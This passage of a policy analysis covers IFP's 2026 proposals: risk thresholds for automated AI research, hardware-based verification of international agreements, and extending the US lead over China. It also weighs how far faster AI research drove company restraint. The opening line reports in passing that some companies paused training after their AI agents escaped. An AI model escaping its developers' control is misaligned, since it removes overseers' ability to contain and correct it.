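The speed-up led people to talk about restraint and to disclose more, but the companies that paused training did so because their agents had escaped. None of these steps shows a company slowing down because its research had become faster, and there is little direct evidence that faster research led companies to drop precautions.

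### Thresholds and a longer lead together

In August, IFP tried to turn the employees' request into a policy. It found evidence that companies were moving quickly towards automated research, but thought it much less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It therefore proposed making any pacing depend on risk thresholds. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would work with companies and outside experts on guidelines that identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing from that research to safety work, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing AI.

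IFP does not think the evidence justifies such limits yet. AI could still improve much faster than it does today under these limits, which are meant to prevent jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Mythos from happening every day.

An international version would need ways to check how other countries are using their chips. A meter in a data centre could record power use, which could indicate what kind of work is running, or an inspector could rerun a small sample of the computations. IFP says these technologies are immature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and test them, with prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught.

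In the same report, IFP advises the United States to extend its lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months, to more than two years in the best case. It cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months. Tighter chip controls could raise the American advantage in computing from tenfold to over a hundredfold. At the growth rates used earlier, another tenfold increase would add 8 to 13 months. Together with the current lead, these gains come to 23 to 28 months, close to IFP's best case. But IFP also says that companies with less computing gain less from distillation, so the two effects overlap and the actual total would be smaller.

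The two aims can support each other, because a country with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety. If American companies stopped while a rival eight months behind continued at the old pace, the rival would catch up in about eight months. A rival two years behind would need about two years. If AI doubled the rival's pace, these periods would shrink to four months and one year. Some of the tools would also serve both aims. For example, a register of who owns advanced chips would help catch smugglers and verify an agreement.

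They conflict if the United States extends its lead by going faster. Most of IFP's measures for extending the lead would slow China down or protect American models from theft, but IFP also wants more electricity and data centres, which would let American companies do more automated research. IFP hopes the companies would use the extra time and computing for safety and commercial products. But they would still be competing with each other, so they would probably need a binding rule to use the time and computing this way. thezvi does not expect companies to be willing to "burn the lead" completely very often.

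China's response is the harder problem. IFP and Anthropic both expect a large lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But if China were two years behind, it might see pacing as a way to keep it there, and export controls and more American spying on Chinese laboratories would strengthen that suspicion. IFP replies that the United States and the Soviet Union verified arms agreements without trusting each other. An agreement on AI might still have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips, which would shorten the lead. The aims are therefore compatible if the United States will give up part of its lead once a threshold is crossed, but not if it treats the lead as an end in itself.

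### How much one year can show

It is impossible to know how many of these steps companies and governments would have taken in 2026 if AI had given researchers no help. The evidence for a large labour uplift comes mainly from Anthropic. IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities generally. Rivals may have reacted to Anthropic's products or public statements without knowing how fast its research was going.

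Money and chips could explain much of the racing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, which gives both a strong reason to release models quickly. Axios adds that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown would cost many people outside the companies money. A company may also release several models in a row because new data centres have come into use.

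The security failures make the evidence on restraint harder to interpret. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the employees' letter, and some people may have signed because of it. Anthropic's June call came almost seven weeks before that disclosure, so the attack cannot explain the company's initial interest in pacing. But the June call and the letter were mostly about research that AI might soon do without people, rather than AI that makes human researchers three times as fast, so companies may have been responding more to the AI they expected to build next than to the help they already had.

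Some of the most important steps are also too recent to judge. By 5 December the rule on rented chips had been in force for 16 days, and the companies still had until the end of the month to hire their auditors.
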